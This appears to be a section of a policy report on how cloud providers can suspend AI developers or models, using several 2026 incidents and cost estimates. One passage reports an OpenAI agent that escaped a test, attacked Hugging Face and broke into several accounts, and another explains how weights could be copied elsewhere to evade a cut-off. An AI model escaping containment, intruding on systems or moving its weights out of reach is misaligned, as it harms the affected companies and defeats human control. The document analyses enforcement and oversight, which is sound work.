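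The decision came 50 days after the article and 41 days after Microsoft opened its review. Microsoft did not close the ministry's account, and Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025) reports that the company's cybersecurity services to Israel continued.

### Google Cloud's mistaken suspension of Railway

Automated enforcement is much faster. On May 19, 2026, Google Cloud suspended the main account of Railway, a company that hosts other developers' software. Railway's report on the outage, *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), describes the suspension as a mistake, part of an automated action that affected many accounts.

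Railway contacted its account manager at Google and regained access nine minutes after the stated time of the suspension. The gap may have been longer, because Railway's monitoring had detected failures ten minutes before that time. After Railway regained access, the disks, machines and network still had to be recovered separately, and the outage lasted about eight hours.

The suspension also cut off services that weren't running on Google's machines. Railway's own servers and those it rented from AWS kept working, but the software that directed visitors to them relied on a system hosted at Google. When that software's stored copies of the routes expired, visitors could no longer reach any of Railway's customers. According to TechRadar's *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (2026), Railway had more than three million users, hosting about ten million services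 and databases.

TechRadar also reports that Google found a surge in abuse across many accounts, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and warned the affected users. Khanduri and De Arkland say Google did not contact individual customers beforehand. Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ (2026) covered it, so outsiders couldn't tell which signal had been wrong or whether a person had checked it.

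### Stopping one model instead of a whole account

Suppose a developer serves five AI models from one account and a regulator bans one of them. A provider that rents out the hardware can suspend the account, but this stops all five. To stop only the banned model, the provider has to know which machines are running it.

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, three days after the models launched (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic disabled both models the same day. *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (am.ee, 2026) reports that existing Fable 5 sessions ended with an error and requests from other companies' software failed, while Anthropic's other models kept working.

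Anthropic could identify the models the order covered, but not the people. The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off everyone, including US citizens (Siddiqui, 2026, *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*). Few online services know their users' nationality, so an order based on nationality is likely to affect many people it wasn't meant for.

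The evidence behind the order was also disputed. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026), Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said it revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. PYMNTS also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that conversations between Amazon's chief executive and US officials had prompted the order. If so, Amazon, a major cloud provider, supplied information, while Anthropic enforced the order.

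#### Recognizing a model on rented hardware

Attestation is a partial solution for models that tenants run themselves. A provider could require all large chatbot services to run on servers like those of Schnabl and colleagues, which do not start if the weights are untested, and could accept only approved hashes.

This works for a list of permitted models but not for a list of banned ones. A developer could change a single weight in a banned model, which would give it a new hash without noticeably changing its behavior. A list of permitted models would stop the altered copy, but developers would need a new approval for every update. The tenant could also run a banned model on an ordinary server.

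Power and network measurements don't solve the problem either. A regulator may need to distinguish a model with safety training from a version of the same model without it, and both perform the same operations on different numbers.

By 2026, model-level enforcement was possible where a company ran the model itself and, at least in prototype, where the tenant accepted attestation. The 2024 conclusion still seems right for ordinary bare-metal rentals.

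#### Stopping an agent that uses someone else's account

Heim and colleagues also wanted providers to be able to stop an AI system that behaved dangerously, such as one that spread like a computer worm. An incident in July 2026 came close to this when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Along the way, the agent ran code in a sandbox belonging to a customer of the cloud platform Modal. According to Khaleej Times' *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026), the customer had left the sandbox open to anyone on the internet.

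Investigators using Modal's account records would have found the customer, who was a victim. Suspending that account would have cut off the agent's access through it, but OpenAI said the agent had broken into four accounts at four services. The model itself presumably ran on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which Modal did not control. OpenAI later deactivated the model.

According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's AI agents compromised a customer at second tech firm Modal*, Modal's chief technology officer said the agent hadn't compromised the platform itself. Neither news outlet mentions Modal cutting off the agent. To do so, Modal would have had to notice that the code in the sandbox wasn't the customer's, even though the customer had set up the sandbox to run any code it received.

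### What a mistaken suspension would cost

Consider a developer training a model on 16,384 H100s, the number used for Llama 3, at an assumed $2 per accelerator-hour. The software saves a checkpoint every hour, which is a copy of the weights and everything else needed to resume. The provider wrongly concludes that the run is illegal and switches off the machines 45 minutes after the last checkpoint:

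Lost work: 16,384 × 0.75 hours = 12,288 accelerator-hours ≈ $25,000

This is a small loss for a 54-day run that costs about $42 million. Leaving accelerators idle while the provider investigates costs more.

| Time until the job resumes | Cost of idle accelerators |
|---|---|
| 9 minutes, as long as Railway waited for its account | $4,900 |
| 8 hours, as long as Railway's outage lasted | $262,000 |
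| 3 days | $2.4 million |
| 41 days, as long as Microsoft took to act after opening its review | $32 million |

The contract would determine who pays for the idle time. A provider could avoid it by renting the accelerators to someone else, but the developer might then wait weeks for another block of 16,384 on one network. If the provider deleted the developer's account and disks, the developer could also lose all progress since the start of the run, which on day 40 would be about $31 million of work. The provider should therefore preserve the checkpoints until the case is closed.

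The provider can also reduce the loss by stopping the job in stages. It first blocks outgoing traffic so that nobody can transfer the weights out. It then tells the developer to save a checkpoint, and stops the machines afterward. Saving a 4 TB checkpoint takes 40 seconds if the storage system can write 100 GB a second. On bare metal, the developer's software has to save the checkpoint, so the provider must leave a narrow administrative connection open.

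#### Customers who depend on the customer

A training run has no users, but suspending the whole account may also take a chatbot offline, and a checkpoint doesn't help people who need the chatbot in the meantime. Railway's users had no contract with Google and no way to appeal to it. Before suspending a large account, a provider should find out which public services depend on it. It could then stop the suspicious cluster and leave the rest running.

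#### Review and appeal

Human review doesn't always prevent mistakes. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reports that Anthropic revoked more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Anthropic told the company that automated systems had detected violations and that staff had reviewed the signals. It didn't identify the rule Belo had allegedly broken, and it directed the company to an online form to appeal. Anthropic later restored the accounts, and Belo's chief technology officer said the suspension had apparently been a false positive. Belo was using a finished model, not renting accelerators, but the same could happen to a cloud customer.

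Each day of delay would cost the developer in the example about $786,000, so an online form with no deadline wouldn't be enough. The developer would need to know which rule it had supposedly broken and what the measurements showed. It would also need a named person with the power to restore service, a first decision within hours, and an appeal to someone outside the provider. The appeal matters most when the provider sells competing AI models.

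A provider shouldn't suspend a customer based on a classifier's flag alone, since most flags could be false among customers who haven't declared any training. It would be safer for the provider to ask the customer about the flag first, and to suspend immediately only if harm is already in progress.

Heim and colleagues want governments to set formal rules for when a developer may lose access to compute; the shutdown clause in California's SB 1047 had no such rules. They also want governments to create communication channels between providers and regulators, decide who has authority over what, and set up a process for appealing and correcting decisions. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal allowed cutoffs only for malicious cyber activity by foreign customers. Heim and colleagues found no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might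 misuse later, and the proposed powers didn't cover models developed in the US.

Under the US remote-access rule, BIS can notify a company that particular chips pose an unacceptable risk of ending up in a restricted data center, and the company then needs a license to supply them, according to National Law Review. This could block an expansion but would leave the machines already in the data center running.

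### What a customer can keep after a cut-off

A provider can delete the copy of a model on its own disks, but it can't delete copies the developer has stored elsewhere. A model the size of Llama 3 has 810 GB of weights, which take about 65 seconds to copy over a connection of 100 gigabits per second and less than two hours over one gigabit per second. A developer who expects to be restricted could send every checkpoint elsewhere as a routine backup. A hardware limit on outgoing data, of the kind RAND proposes to stop theft, would prevent this if it were in place before training began.

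Running the copied model takes far less hardware than training it. Two servers with eight H100s each have 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, enough to hold the model's 810 GB. Closing a cluster of 16,384 accelerators therefore wouldn't stop the developer from running the model on 16 accelerators somewhere else. A checkpoint from an unfinished run may also be good enough to use.

The developer could also finish the training at another provider. If the first provider stopped a 54-day run on day 40, the developer would need another 14 days on a cluster of the same size, or 56 days on 4,096 accelerators, assuming equal efficiency. A cut-off in the first week would leave nearly all the training to do.

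The Israeli unit seems to have moved its surveillance data before Microsoft acted. According to an excerpt from the *Guardian*'s coverage published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the data appears to have left the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to move it to Amazon Web Services. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the *Guardian*'s request for comment.

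Providers could share the names of suspended customers so that other providers know to refuse them. This would make a suspension harder to evade, except for customers who used a shell company or owned their own chips. Mistaken suspensions would also do more harm, because an honest developer might be unable to rent from any other provider while it appealed.

To keep the Israeli unit's data in place, Microsoft would have had to block outgoing transfers almost as soon as the article appeared, before checking the allegations against its own records. A provider that wants to stop a developer from moving its weights elsewhere would also have to act on early suspicions, which are more likely to be wrong.
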